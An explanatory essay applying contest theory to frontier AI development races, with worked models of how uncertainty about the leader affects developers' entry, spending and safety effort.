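# What contest theory predicts about entry, spending and safety effort in frontier AI races

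## Contests, prizes and three kinds of uncertainty about the leader

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies rivals who spend money, time or labour to win a prize and cannot recover what they spent if they lose. Lawsuits, lobbying and wars are all examples, as Sheremeta noted in *Experimental Research on Contests* (2018). Researchers have also applied the theory to the development of advanced AI since at least 2013. It is often hard to tell who is ahead in AI development, and that uncertainty should affect how many firms join, how much they spend and how much care they take. Whether it raises or lowers each of these depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

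### Two firms and one market

Suppose two firms compete for a market that will be worth 100 million dollars to the winner and nothing to the loser. Both must pay for their research before they learn who has won. The prize is the difference between what the winner and the loser earn from the market, here the full 100 million. If the loser could still earn 40 million, the prize would shrink to 60 million.

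A contest also needs a rule, called the contest success function, that turns everyone's spending into each contestant's chance of winning. Under the simplest rule, a firm's chance equals its share of total spending, so a firm that spends 30 million against a rival's 10 million has a 75% chance of winning. With a prize of 100 million, it makes on average 75 minus 30, or 45 million, and the rival makes 25 minus 10, or 15 million.

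The rival could do better by spending more, so these choices are not stable. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no contestant can gain by changing its own choice alone. In this example, each firm spends 25 million and expects a profit of 25 million. A firm that spent 20 or 30 million instead would expect slightly less. Both firms would expect more profit if they spent 5 million each, since their chances would still be even, but either could then gain by spending more.

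Together the firms spend 50 million competing for a prize of 100 million, so rent dissipation, the share of the prize's value that contestants together spend trying to win it, is one half. Fortune (2026) reported on a contest model from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, in which competition drives up AI firms' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, mostly data centres and chips). As this spending rises, the sector's total payoffs minus its investment costs fall, and in bad scenarios they turn negative.

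Decisiveness measures how strongly a small lead in effort or capability raises the chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula that covers the whole range. If one contestant spends $x$ and the other $y$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{x^R}{x^R + y^R}$$

where a larger exponent $R$ makes the contest more decisive. With 30 million against 10 million, the bigger spender wins 63% of the time when $R$ is one half, 75% when $R$ is 1 and 96% when $R$ is 3.

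### The standard forms

When $R$ equals 1, the formula gives the lottery contest, in which every dollar works like a ticket in a draw. Tullock had lobbying in mind. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, describe two bidders for a political favour. The higher bidder cannot be sure of winning, because the politician may have other considerations or may judge the bids imperfectly. The formula fits research rivalry better than this origin suggests. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014), in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, cite a proof that an innovation tournament is strategically equivalent to a Tullock contest in which the prize depends on what the contestants do.

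In an all-pay auction, the highest spender wins for certain and everyone pays. Tullock's formula approaches this case as $R$ grows without limit. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, has published a teacher's account of a classroom version. The teacher offers 100 dollars to the student who puts the most money in an envelope, then keeps all the envelopes. A student who bids 30 dollars against a classmate's 31 loses the 30. The teacher sometimes makes a profit of 50 dollars or more, which means the class has spent at least 150 dollars to win 100. Baye and colleagues proved that two players in equilibrium would not, on average, spend more than the prize is worth.

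The rank-order tournament, which Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen introduced in 1981, awards fixed prizes for relative position. Each contestant's output is effort plus luck, and the highest output always wins, so luck affects the result only through output. Luck that affects everyone equally does not change the ranking. For example, a chip shortage that delayed every AI company by three months would not change who leads, but a fire in one company's data centre might.

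All these forms decide the winner in a single round. In a patent race, each firm keeps spending until someone makes the breakthrough, which comes at a random date. In models that Doraszelski (2003) calls memoryless, a firm's past research doesn't affect its current chance of success, so a firm with ten years of work behind it is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than a newcomer with the same budget. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg and his co-authors objected that such a game is hardly a race, since nobody can pull ahead. If past work does count, a follower may drop out even when its chances are almost as good as the leader's, unless it can jump ahead. Whether it can depends on the technology and on what each firm knows about the other.

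### Frontier AI as a contest

The contestants are the frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability then available. In December 2026 a short list would include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), all five signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety controls and audits, on September 29, 2026. The sixth signatory, Nvidia, is better described as a supplier, since it sells chips to developers. A fuller list would add developers in China and the neolabs, recent research-first start-ups that raise large sums before they have a product. Some writers treat states as the contestants instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, assumes a race between the United States and China.

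The papers differ much more about the prize. Gan takes it to be commercial leadership and puts only part of each company's stake into the contest, one half in the illustrative baseline. In *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, firms compete for "a few dominant positions", so coming second or third may still pay well. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) treats the prize as something closer to decisive power, assuming that the first true AI will be powerful enough to transform the world. In the two-firm lottery above, equilibrium spending rises in proportion to the prize, so a company that expects decisive power will rationally spend far more than would make sense to one that expects to sell subscriptions.

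Developers spend mostly on compute, which includes chips, data centres and electricity. Gan divides compute between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. These shares are assumptions for a scenario, not measurements of a real company. Past work matters in the scenario because stronger AI models speed up the research that produces their successors.

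AI spending fits contest theory only in part. The theory covers spending that a loser cannot get back, but chips that serve customers earn revenue whether or not their owner comes first. If a data centre costs 10 billion dollars and would still earn 7 billion for a developer that ended up third, only 3 billion is at stake. A failed training run, by contrast, recovers almost nothing. The data centre keeps its value only while demand holds. AI hardware is specialised, and in *The AI investment race* firms that have to sell it in a bust get fire-sale prices, with losses that grow with their debts. The recoverable share of capital expenditure is therefore lowest when a losing developer would need it.

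A developer can give up safety effort as well as money to win. Safety effort means the resources, time or restraint that lower the chance of a disaster but slow a developer down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has some capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6, for a score of 0.3. A rival with a capability of only 0.7 can beat it by cutting safety to 0.3, for a score of 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%.

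The prize tempts the rival to take the risk. In this model, the prize is enmity, which is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with zero enmity does not care who wins as long as the AI works, so it has no reason to take the risk.

### Three ways of not knowing who leads

People who call the AI race wide open can mean at least three things, and contest theory treats them differently.

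Outcome noise is uncertainty that arises because luck can overturn the ranking. A developer with the most chips may still lose to one that stumbles on a better training method. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts this into a formula in which the leader wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the leader's advantage in capability and $\sigma$ is the amount of technological uncertainty. With an advantage of 1, the leader wins 98% of the time if $\sigma$ is 0.25 and only 56% of the time if $\sigma$ is 4. Low decisiveness and high outcome noise are two descriptions of the same situation.

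Hidden capability creates uncertainty about the leader because rivals cannot see each other's progress. A developer may finish a much stronger model and use it internally for months while competitors can judge only the products on sale. Hopenhayn and Squintani model a patent race in which each firm's breakthrough comes at a random date and the other firms do not observe it. A developer can even be uncertain about its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues remark that AI teams have a fair idea of their own resources and knowledge but cannot tell how capable they are, because they do not know how hard the problem is or which route leads to a solution.

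When the ranking is close, it can be uncertain who will lead even without luck or secrecy. The contestants are near each other and change places, as when new models from different companies take turns at the top of a public benchmark. Everyone can see the current order, but no one can be confident that it will hold next month.

The difference matters because races with the same odds can create very different incentives. In the formula above, a leader wins 55% of the time with an advantage of 0.2 and a $\sigma$ of 1, and also with an advantage of 2 and a $\sigma$ of 10. But a capability gain of 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to the leader's chances in the first race and about a quarter of a point in the second. The reward for extra effort, or for skipping a safety test, is therefore ten times as large in the first race, where the contestants are close and luck plays little part.

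Noisier outcomes should reduce effort in a contest. Sheremeta lists this among the standard predictions, and laboratory experiments support it. The same logic applies to safety. In the model from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), more decisive races are usually more dangerous. A close ranking, by contrast, increases the danger, at least where small leads decide the outcome. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone can see everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead, and a team with a rival right behind it gives up nearly all its precautions.

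It is harder to say whether hiding capability makes a race more or less dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found the least danger when no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, a result they called surprising. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that revealing capabilities can increase or reduce danger. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners on safety. Secrecy may therefore improve safety when rivals are close and reduce it when they are far apart.

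### Where the picture may fail

In many markets several firms make money at once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that both go on earning, each with profits that rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Sharing a prize need not change the contest much, because a firm that cares only about average profit values three quarters of a 100-million-dollar market as much as a three-quarters chance of the whole. The contest weakens when the loser does nearly as well as the winner, because then there is little to win. Gan works out an extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and the contest disappears.

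A more serious difficulty is that spending on AI can create products and customers that did not exist before, whereas the favour that Tullock's bidders want is worth the same whatever they bid. High spending alone is therefore not evidence of waste. *The AI investment race* addresses this by comparing investment with the socially efficient level, and still finds an excess of about half in its conservative baseline. That figure comes from a calibrated model and depends on its winner-take-most assumption.

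Some customers may also pay for safety. Subtracting safety from capability, as Armstrong and colleagues do, makes sense only if precautions always set a developer back in the race. If banks or hospitals refuse to buy unreliable models, part of a developer's safety effort helps it win, and competition would increase that part. The size of this effect probably depends on who bears the harm. Buyers will pay to avoid errors that hurt their own business, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would affect everyone, which is the kind of harm the race models are about.

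Applying contest theory to frontier AI, with these reservations, means answering three questions. Does uncertainty about the leader encourage more firms to enter, or does the cost of staying close deter them? Does that uncertainty raise or lower firms' total spending relative to the value of the prize? How much safety effort will a developer give up to stay ahead of rivals whose position it can only partly see?

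## How much contestants spend in theory

The two-firm lottery in which each firm spends 25 million dollars to compete for 100 million is one case of a general formula for total spending by any number of equal contestants. Changing the formula's assumptions one at a time shows how uncertainty about the leader affects spending. The number of contestants is fixed here, but if firms could join freely, it would depend on the profit left for them. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

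### Equal contestants

Suppose $n$ firms compete for a prize worth $V$ in a Tullock contest with decisiveness $r$. If every rival spends $y$, a firm that spends $x$ expects a profit of

$$\frac{x^r}{x^r+(n-1)y^r}\,V-x$$

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. Setting the derivative of its profit to zero gives

$$\frac{r(n-1)\,x^{r-1}y^r}{\left(x^r+(n-1)y^r\right)^2}\,V=1$$

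Equal firms face the same problem and choose the same amount, so $y=x$. The left side then shrinks to $r(n-1)V/(n^2x)$, and solving for $x$ gives each firm's spending. Multiplying by $n$ gives the total:

$$x=\frac{r(n-1)V}{n^2}\qquad\qquad nx=\frac{r(n-1)V}{n}$$

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, reports the same solution. For a prize of 100 it implies the following amounts.

| Firms | Each spends ($r=1$) | Total ($r=1$) | Profit per firm ($r=1$) | Total ($r=\tfrac12$) |
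|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 45 |

Each extra rival makes every firm spend less, but total spending rises towards $rV$. Tullock (2008), in a reprint of his 1980 chapter, complained that most writers on lobbying assumed contestants would use up the whole prize. They overlooked the difference between average and marginal cost. The last million a firm spends in the two-firm lottery raises its chance of winning by one percentage point and only just pays for itself, while the earlier millions raised its chance by more.

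The formula fails when the contest is too decisive. For two firms, it holds up to $r=2$, where total spending reaches the full 100. At $r=3$, it gives spending of 75 each, or 150 in total. This is not an equilibrium, because each firm would lose 25 on average and would do better by staying out. Baye and colleagues showed that when $r$ is above 2, the firms must randomise, because a rival could exploit any predictable amount. If they can spend any fraction of a dollar, their total spending equals the value of the prize on average. Making a very decisive contest a little noisier therefore does not reduce average spending. Reducing $r$ from 5 to 3 leaves it at 100, while reducing $r$ from 2 to 1 halves it.

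### When one firm is ahead

Now let the first firm's effort count $a$ times as much as the second's. In AI, this could mean that the leader has better training methods and gets $a$ times as much out of each dollar of computing. With $r=1$, if the firms spend $x$ and $y$, the leader wins with probability $ax/(ax+y)$. The conditions for the leader and the laggard are

$$\frac{ay}{(ax+y)^2}\,V=1\qquad\qquad\frac{ax}{(ax+y)^2}\,V=1$$

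Both can hold only if $x=y$, so the two firms spend the same amount, $aV/(1+a)^2$, and together they spend

$$\frac{2aV}{(1+a)^2}$$

For a prize of 100, the two firms spend a total of 50 when they are equal, 32 when the leader's effort counts four times as much as the laggard's, and 18 when it counts nine times as much. This drop in spending as the gap widens is called the discouragement effect. Across the same three cases, the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80% to 90%, and its expected profit rises from 25 to 64 to 81. The laggard's expected profit falls from 25 to 4 to 1.

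A leader and a laggard should spend the same, because a given percentage increase in spending raises either firm's chance of winning by the same amount. If either firm spends 1% more, the odds move by 1% in its favour. That raises its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points when the odds are even, 0.16 points when they are 80 to 20, and only 0.09 points when they are 90 to 10. Corchón gives the general rule for this case, which is that each firm spends the prize multiplied by both firms' chances of winning. With a prize of 100 and odds of 80 to 20, each spends 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16.

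In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) examine whether this result extends beyond Tullock's formula. They argue that the discouragement effect, in which the laggard gives up and the leader then relaxes, has no robust basis in theory, at least in contests with a single round. Up to a change of variables, they found only one widely used model in which both firms cut their effort in this way. In most others, a small advantage moves the two firms' efforts in opposite directions. In their opening example, where luck adds to output and the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, an advantage raises the leader's effort by more than it lowers the laggard's, so total effort grows. That example assumes that both firms stay active, which a laggard would do only if luck gave it a reasonable chance of winning.

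The effect of inequality on total spending also depends on how the inequality arises. Suppose two firms are equally capable but value the prize at $v_1$ and $v_2$. In the lottery contest, they spend a total of $v_1v_2/(v_1+v_2)$. If both values are 100, the total is 50. Changing the values to 150 and 50 lowers it to 37.5, as the discouragement effect suggests. But if one firm's value rises to 300 while the other's stays at 100, the total rises to 75, even though the firms are less equal. A firm that pulls ahead because it expects far more customers may therefore increase total spending, even if its rival spends less. Tests of the discouragement effect outside AI have also given mixed results.

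### When nobody knows who is ahead

Discouragement seems to depend on the laggard knowing that it is behind, so hiding the ranking should raise spending. In the lottery contest it doesn't. Suppose both firms know that one of them has a fourfold advantage but neither knows which, and each thinks it equally likely to be the leader. A firm that spends $x$ against $y$ wins with probability

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{ax}{ax+y}+\frac12\cdot\frac{x}{x+ay}$$

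When the two firms spend the same amount, $x$, an extra dollar raises both fractions by $a/\left((1+a)^2x\right)$. Their average rises by the same amount, so the equilibrium condition does not change. Each firm still spends $aV/(1+a)^2$, or 16, and the total is still 32.

An extra dollar is worth as much to the leader as to the laggard, so a firm can decide how much to spend without knowing which it is. Both spend less when they know the race is lopsided, but hiding this does not change their average spending. If the advantage is equally likely to be ninefold or absent, firms that can see it spend either 18 or 50, an average of 34, and firms that cannot see it always spend 34.

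The result is less simple when each firm knows its own strength but not its rivals'. In *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information*, Wasser (2010) gives each contestant a cost per unit of effort between 0.5 and 1.5, with every value equally likely. The firm with the lowest cost may therefore pay as little as a third of what the firm with the highest cost pays for the same effort. He compares expected total spending, as a percentage of the prize, under three assumptions about who knows what.

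| Firms | Everyone knows all costs | Each knows only its own cost | Nobody knows any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.8 | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 65.3 | 72.1 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 71.4 | 77.5 | 90.0 |

Secrecy about costs hardly affects spending with two firms, but with ten it adds six points, and complete ignorance adds almost nineteen. When costs are public, firms with high costs spend little or nothing because they can see that they face several rivals with lower costs. When costs are hidden, more of them keep competing. But spending and effort can move in different directions. With two firms, complete ignorance produces the highest spending but the least effort, because firms with high costs no longer limit their effort and firms with low costs no longer increase theirs.

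Wasser found that whether firms spend more when costs are public or private depends on how costs vary, how many firms compete and how much luck there is. He adds luck by crediting every contestant with some free effort. In an example with two firms, each credited with a quarter of a unit of effort, firms that know nothing about costs spend nothing, while informed firms spend about 6% of the prize.

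All these contestants have correct beliefs about the odds. But when the ranking is unclear, every firm may believe that it is the best. *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* (2025) models contestants who each overestimate the effect of their own effort by a factor $\lambda$. In a lottery contest, every firm then acts as if it had an advantage of $\lambda$ over $n-1$ equal rivals, and the earlier derivation gives spending per firm of

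$$\frac{\lambda(n-1)V}{(\lambda+n-1)^2}$$

With two firms and $\lambda=4$, each firm spends 16, as if one of them had a fourfold advantage. Each holds back because it believes it is ahead, and at least one of them is wrong. With ten firms, overconfidence can raise spending instead. If each believes that its effort counts double ($\lambda=2$), each spends 14.9 and together they spend 149 on a prize of 100. A firm that expects to win 10% of the time has plenty of room to raise its chances, so it spends more if it believes its effort is more effective. More overconfidence raises spending as long as $\lambda$ is below $n-1$ and lowers it after that. Overconfidence can therefore push total spending above the value of the prize, which cannot happen on average when firms judge the odds correctly.

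### The all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction the highest spender always wins, so information about rivals is more useful than in the lottery. If two equal firms compete for a prize of 100 and one spends a fixed amount, the other can beat it by spending slightly more, so both must randomise. In equilibrium each is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100. A firm that spends 30 therefore wins 30% of the time and breaks even on average, as it would with any other amount in that range. Each firm spends 50 on average, so the average total is 100, twice the total in the lottery. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, proved that the average total stays at 100 with three or more equal contestants, even though that spending can then be split among them in infinitely many ways.

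An advantage reduces total spending much more here than in the lottery. The laggard never spends more than 100, so a leader whose effort counts $a$ times as much never needs to spend more than $100/a$. The leader is equally likely to spend any amount between zero and that limit, and spends $50/a$ on average. The laggard stays out with probability $1-1/a$ and is otherwise equally likely to spend any amount up to 100, which also averages $50/a$. Total spending is therefore $100/a$. It is 100 with no advantage, 25 with a fourfold advantage and 11 with a ninefold advantage. In the lottery, the totals for the same three cases are 50, 32 and 18.

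If the firms instead value the prize differently, with $v_1$ the higher value and $v_2$ the lower, the stronger firm spends $v_2/2$ on average. The weaker firm takes part with probability $v_2/v_1$ and then also spends $v_2/2$ on average, so the expected total is

$$\frac{v_2}{2}\left(1+\frac{v_2}{v_1}\right)$$

With values of 100 and 50, average total spending is 37.5. A third firm with a value of 40 would spend nothing. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) uses unequal values to explain why few groups lobby for a political favour and why they spend little compared with what it is worth. A second challenger with a value of 50 doesn't raise the total either. If both challengers behave alike, the formulas in Baye and colleagues' 1996 paper give an average total of about 36, slightly less than with one challenger.

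To see what secrecy does, suppose each of two firms draws its value independently from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. If both values are public, the formula above applies to each pair. Call the higher value $H$. The lower value $L$ is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to $H$, so $L$ averages $H/2$ and $L^2$ averages $H^2/3$. The expected total for a given $H$ is

$$\frac12\left(\frac H2+\frac H3\right)=\frac{5H}{12}$$

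The higher of two such draws averages 66.7, and five twelfths of that is 27.8.

If each firm knows only its own value, it no longer has to randomise, because its rival cannot predict its bid. Let a firm with value $v$ spend $b(v)$, an amount that rises with $v$. A firm that spends as if its value were $z$ beats every rival with a value below $z$, so it wins with probability $z/100$ and expects

$$v\cdot\frac{z}{100}-b(z)$$

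In equilibrium, the best choice must be $z=v$, which requires $b'(v)=v/100$. A firm that values the prize at zero spends nothing, so $b(v)=v^2/200$. The average of $v^2$ over values from 0 to 100 is 3,333, so each firm spends 16.7 on average and the two together spend 33.3. Hiding the values therefore raises average total spending by a fifth, from 27.8 to 33.3.

The average combines two opposite effects. Secrecy raises spending when the firms' values are far apart and lowers it when they are close. Suppose the values are 80 and 20. If both firms know this, they spend a total of 12.5, since the weaker one usually stays out and the stronger one can spend less. If neither knows the other's value, they spend 34. But if both values are 80, they spend 80 when both firms know this and 64 when neither knows the other's value. Two evenly matched frontier developers might therefore spend less if neither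 could see how close the other was.

Morath and Münster (2008), in *Private versus complete information in auctions*, proved that, in general, an all-pay auction raises less money when values are public than when they are private, provided the values are independent. Kovenock, Morath and Münster found that sharing information instead raises effort when the prize is worth the same to everyone and each contestant has only partial information about its value. Companies deciding how much to invest in AI don't know exactly how strong their rivals are or how large the market will be. Pooling what they know about their own strengths should lower spending, but pooling their market forecasts should raise it. Kovenock, Morath and Münster also found that an industry might agree to the first kind of sharing but never to the second.

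### The tournament and the role of luck

Lazear and Rosen's rank-order tournament, where output is effort plus luck, makes the effect of luck easiest to see. Let $g$ be the probability density of the difference between the two firms' luck, so $g(0)$ measures how likely their luck is to cancel out almost exactly. If an effort of $e$ costs $c(e)$, equal firms choose the effort at which

$$V\,g(0)=c'(e)$$

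The left side is the prize multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning from a little more effort, and the right side is the cost of that extra effort. A small improvement changes the result only when the outputs would otherwise have been almost tied. When luck varies more, near ties are rarer, so $g(0)$ is lower and firms choose less effort.

Suppose the prize is 100, the cost of effort is $e^2/2$ and each firm's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. Then $g(0)$ is about 0.071. Each firm chooses an effort of about 7.1, which costs about 25, so the two firms together spend about 50. If the standard deviation doubles to 8, effort halves. Because the cost of effort rises with its square, total spending falls by three quarters, to about 12.

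With a known gap $\Delta$ between the firms, the condition becomes $Vg(\Delta)=c'(e)$ for both. In the first example, a gap of one standard deviation of the difference in luck lowers the total from 50 to 18. If luck is equally likely to favour either firm by any given amount, $g(\Delta)$ equals $g(-\Delta)$, so firms that know the size of the gap but not which of them is ahead choose the same effort as firms that know both. Drugov and Ryvkin point out that this tournament is essentially the same model as the Tullock contest, and that one particular distribution of luck turns it into that contest.

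The rule that more luck lowers effort holds only for fairly close rivals. When the gap is larger than one standard deviation of the difference in luck, a little more luck raises effort, because the laggard now has a chance of winning and the leader a risk of losing. With a gap of three standard deviations, the firms in the first example spend almost nothing, and doubling the luck raises their total only to 1.3. The Tullock contest shows the same reversal. If one firm has a ninefold advantage, reducing $r$ from 1 to one half raises total spending from 18 to 18.75, while between equal firms it halves the total. Unpredictable breakthroughs should therefore reduce spending in a close race but may increase it in a lopsided one.

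### Races over several stages

Frontier AI looks more like a series of rounds than a single one, with firms seeing new models appear and deciding whether to keep competing. Fudenberg and Koh trace this part of the theory to the 1983 paper by Fudenberg and his co-authors and to Christopher Harris and John Vickers's 1985 and 1987 papers, in which firms observe their rivals' progress and respond to it.

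Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to win two stages. Each stage is a lottery contest. The solution works backwards from the last possible stage, which the firms reach if each has won once. That stage decides who gets the prize, so each firm spends 25 and expects a profit of 25.

In the second stage, one firm leads by one win. The leader gets 100 if it wins and a level race, worth 25 to it, if it loses, so it has 75 at stake. The laggard can only draw level, so it has 25 at stake. *Two-Player Asymmetric Contests with Ratio-Form Contest Success Functions* (Baik, 2004) showed that in such contests the ratio of the contestants' efforts equals the ratio of their stakes. The leader spends 14.1 and the laggard 4.7, a total of 18.8, and the leader wins the stage three times out of four.

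In the first stage, a win leads to a position worth 67.2 and a loss to one worth 1.6. Each firm spends 16.4, a quarter of the difference, for a total of 32.8. Total spending across all stages averages 64, allowing for the one race in four that goes to a third stage. This is more than the 50 that the firms would spend in a single round, because each early win also reduces the rival's incentive to spend.

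Firms therefore compete hardest when they are level, especially near the finish. Harris and Vickers found the same pattern in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where progress depends partly on chance. In their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes.

Withdrawal is more abrupt if each stage is an all-pay auction. In a deciding stage between level firms, the firms together spend the full value of the prize on average, so neither expects to gain from reaching that stage. A firm that loses the first stage therefore has no reason to catch up, and it gives up. All the spending, 100 on average, takes place in the first stage, and the leader then wins by spending almost nothing more. Fudenberg and his co-authors called this outcome ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead. In Harris and Vickers' *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of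 a Race* (1985), where progress involves no luck, one firm gives up and the other advances at the pace it would have chosen alone. An outsider who saw the industry only after the first stage would find one firm spending modestly and could not tell that there had been a race.

The possibility of leapfrogging gives the laggard a reason to keep competing, but it mainly spreads spending over a longer period. Suppose that a laggard that wins the second stage has a one-in-five chance of a breakthrough that takes it straight to the prize. In the all-pay version, the laggard now has 20 to gain and stays in the race one time in five. Average second-stage spending rises from almost nothing to 12. But a first-stage lead is less valuable when a rival can jump past it, so first-stage spending falls from 100 to 80. Races that reach a third stage add the remaining 8, so the overall average is still 100.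 In the lottery version, the same chance of a breakthrough raises the overall average only from 64 to 66.

Fudenberg and his co-authors also showed that leapfrogging is possible when firms see their rivals' effort only after a lag. A follower can then speed up unnoticed and take the lead before the leader responds, so a leader that knows this cannot safely slow down.

Hiding the score raises average total spending in the staged lottery. If neither firm learns who won the first stage, each has an even chance of having 75 or 25 at stake in the second, so each acts on the average of 50 and spends 12.5. The leader spends slightly less than it would if it knew its position, but the laggard spends almost three times as much. The laggard also wins more often, so half of all races go to a third stage instead of a quarter. A first-stage lead is worth less, and first-stage spending falls to 25, but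 the average total for the whole race rises from 64 to 75. Hiding the score matters here because the leader has more at stake than the laggard, whereas in a single lottery both firms had the same prize to gain, so concealing the leader's identity changed nothing.

Secrecy can also make a race last longer. In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (2011), Hopenhayn and Squintani ask when a firm should stop improving a secret invention and patent it. Waiting improves the invention but gives a rival time to file first. On average, firms wait longer when progress is secret than when it is public. The model does not predict spending directly, but if firms kept paying for research while they waited, the delay would add to the total.

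The table below shows how each kind of uncertainty affects expected total spending. Unless noted otherwise, there are two firms and the prize is worth 100. In the all-pay case with hidden values, each firm values the prize at between 0 and 100.

| Model | More outcome noise | Hidden capability | Closer ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock contest | Lowers spending between level firms (50 to 25 when $r$ falls from 1 to ½); can raise it slightly when one firm is far ahead | No change if neither firm knows who has the advantage; with private costs, almost no change for two firms and a rise from 71 to 78 for ten in Wasser's example | Raises spending (18 to 50 as a ninefold advantage disappears) |
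| All-pay auction | No change between level firms until $r$ falls below 2, then lowers spending | Raises spending if values are independent (27.8 to 33.3); lowers it if the uncertainty is about a prize worth the same to all | Raises spending (11 to 100 as a ninefold advantage disappears) |
| Rank-order tournament | Lowers spending between level firms (50 to 12 when luck doubles); raises it when the gap is large compared with luck | No change if neither firm knows who is ahead | Raises spending (18 to 50 as a gap of one standard deviation closes) |
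| Race to two stage wins | Lowers the overall total (100 with all-pay stages, 64 with lotteries); leapfrogging moves spending to later stages | Raises the overall total (64 to 75 with lottery stages) | Raises spending per stage (19 when one firm leads, 33 or 50 when they are level) |

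## How many contestants enter in theory

Each firm in a lottery contest expects a profit, which attracts newcomers. Under free entry, firms keep joining until one more would expect a loss. The number of contestants depends on the value of the prize, how strongly spending affects the chance of winning, and the cost of joining.

The cost of joining, $F$, includes what a frontier developer pays before it can compete at all, for example to hire a research team and rent a first large cluster of chips. It also includes the profit that the firm gives up elsewhere. *Endogenous entry in contests* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2010) defines $F$ as what a contestant could earn by staying out, and Corchón treats it similarly. More firms therefore join an AI race when other uses of their money become less profitable.

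### The free-entry number

In a lottery contest between $n$ equal firms, each firm wins $V/n$ on average and spends $(n-1)V/n^2$, which leaves it $V/n^2$. Firms join as long as this covers the entry cost, so entry stops when

$$\frac{V}{n^2}=F\qquad\text{or}\qquad n=\sqrt{\frac{V}{F}}$$

rounded down to a whole number. If the prize is worth 1,000 and entry costs 10, both in billions of dollars, ten firms join. Each spends 90 on the contest, wins 100 on average and has just enough left to cover its entry cost. Together they spend 900 on competing and 100 on joining, which is the whole value of the prize.

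For other levels of decisiveness, Corchón's condition is that the profit per firm, $V(n-r(n-1))/n^2$, equals $F$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{(1-r)V+\sqrt{(1-r)^2V^2+4rFV}}{2F}$$

For the same prize and entry cost, rounding down gives the following results.

| Decisiveness $r$ | Firms that enter | Each spends on competing | Total spent on competing | Total entry costs | Total outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
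| 0.5 | 50 | 9.8 | 490 | 500 | 990 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 225 | 900 | 40 | 940 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 375 | 750 | 20 | 770 |

Noisier outcomes therefore lead more firms to enter. When luck matters more, each firm has less reason to spend and keeps more of the prize, which leaves room for others. Fu, Jiao and Lu (2014), in *Contests with endogenous entry*, likewise describe how a more decisive contest leaves less for participants and so keeps firms out. If the number of firms is fixed, halving $r$ halves their total spending on competing. With free entry, halving $r$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the total outlay, including entry costs, by only 1%, because the additional firms' entry costs offset nearly all of the savings on competing.

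The economist Corcoran argued that total spending in the long run does not depend on decisiveness, $r$. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* accepts this but adds that $r$ must lie between 1 and 2 for profits to reach zero. Without an entry cost, profit disappears once $r/(r-1)$ firms have joined, which is six firms when $r$ is 1.2 and three when it is 1.5. When $r$ is 1 or less, one more firm could always make a small profit, so only an entry cost limits the number of firms.

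The number of firms must be a whole number, which matters when few enter. With $r$ at 1.5, a third firm would expect to gain nothing from the contest and would lose its entry cost, so only two firms enter, and they share a profit of 230. With $r$ above 1.96, a second firm could not recover its entry cost. One firm then has the prize to itself, and the total outlay falls to 10.

That last result assumes that firms see one another join. In the model of Morgan and colleagues, firms see every decision immediately, and they join as early as they can because only a limited number of places are profitable. If firms must decide without seeing what others do, the number of entrants is random. Suppose twenty equal firms are considering an all-pay auction for the same prize. A firm that joins and spends almost nothing wins only if nobody else has joined, and in equilibrium its expected winnings must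 equal the entry cost of 10. The chance that nobody else joins is therefore 1%, so each firm joins with a probability of about 22%. On average, 4.3 firms join and the total outlay is 992, though the number of entrants may by chance be two or seven.

### When everyone can see the ranking

When firms are unequal and their ranking is known, only the strongest take part in an all-pay auction. The two firms that value the prize most compete. The one that values it most expects to earn the difference between their values, and every other firm expects to earn nothing. *Silent Interests and All-Pay Auctions* (Konrad, 2005) restates this result, which comes from Baye and colleagues.

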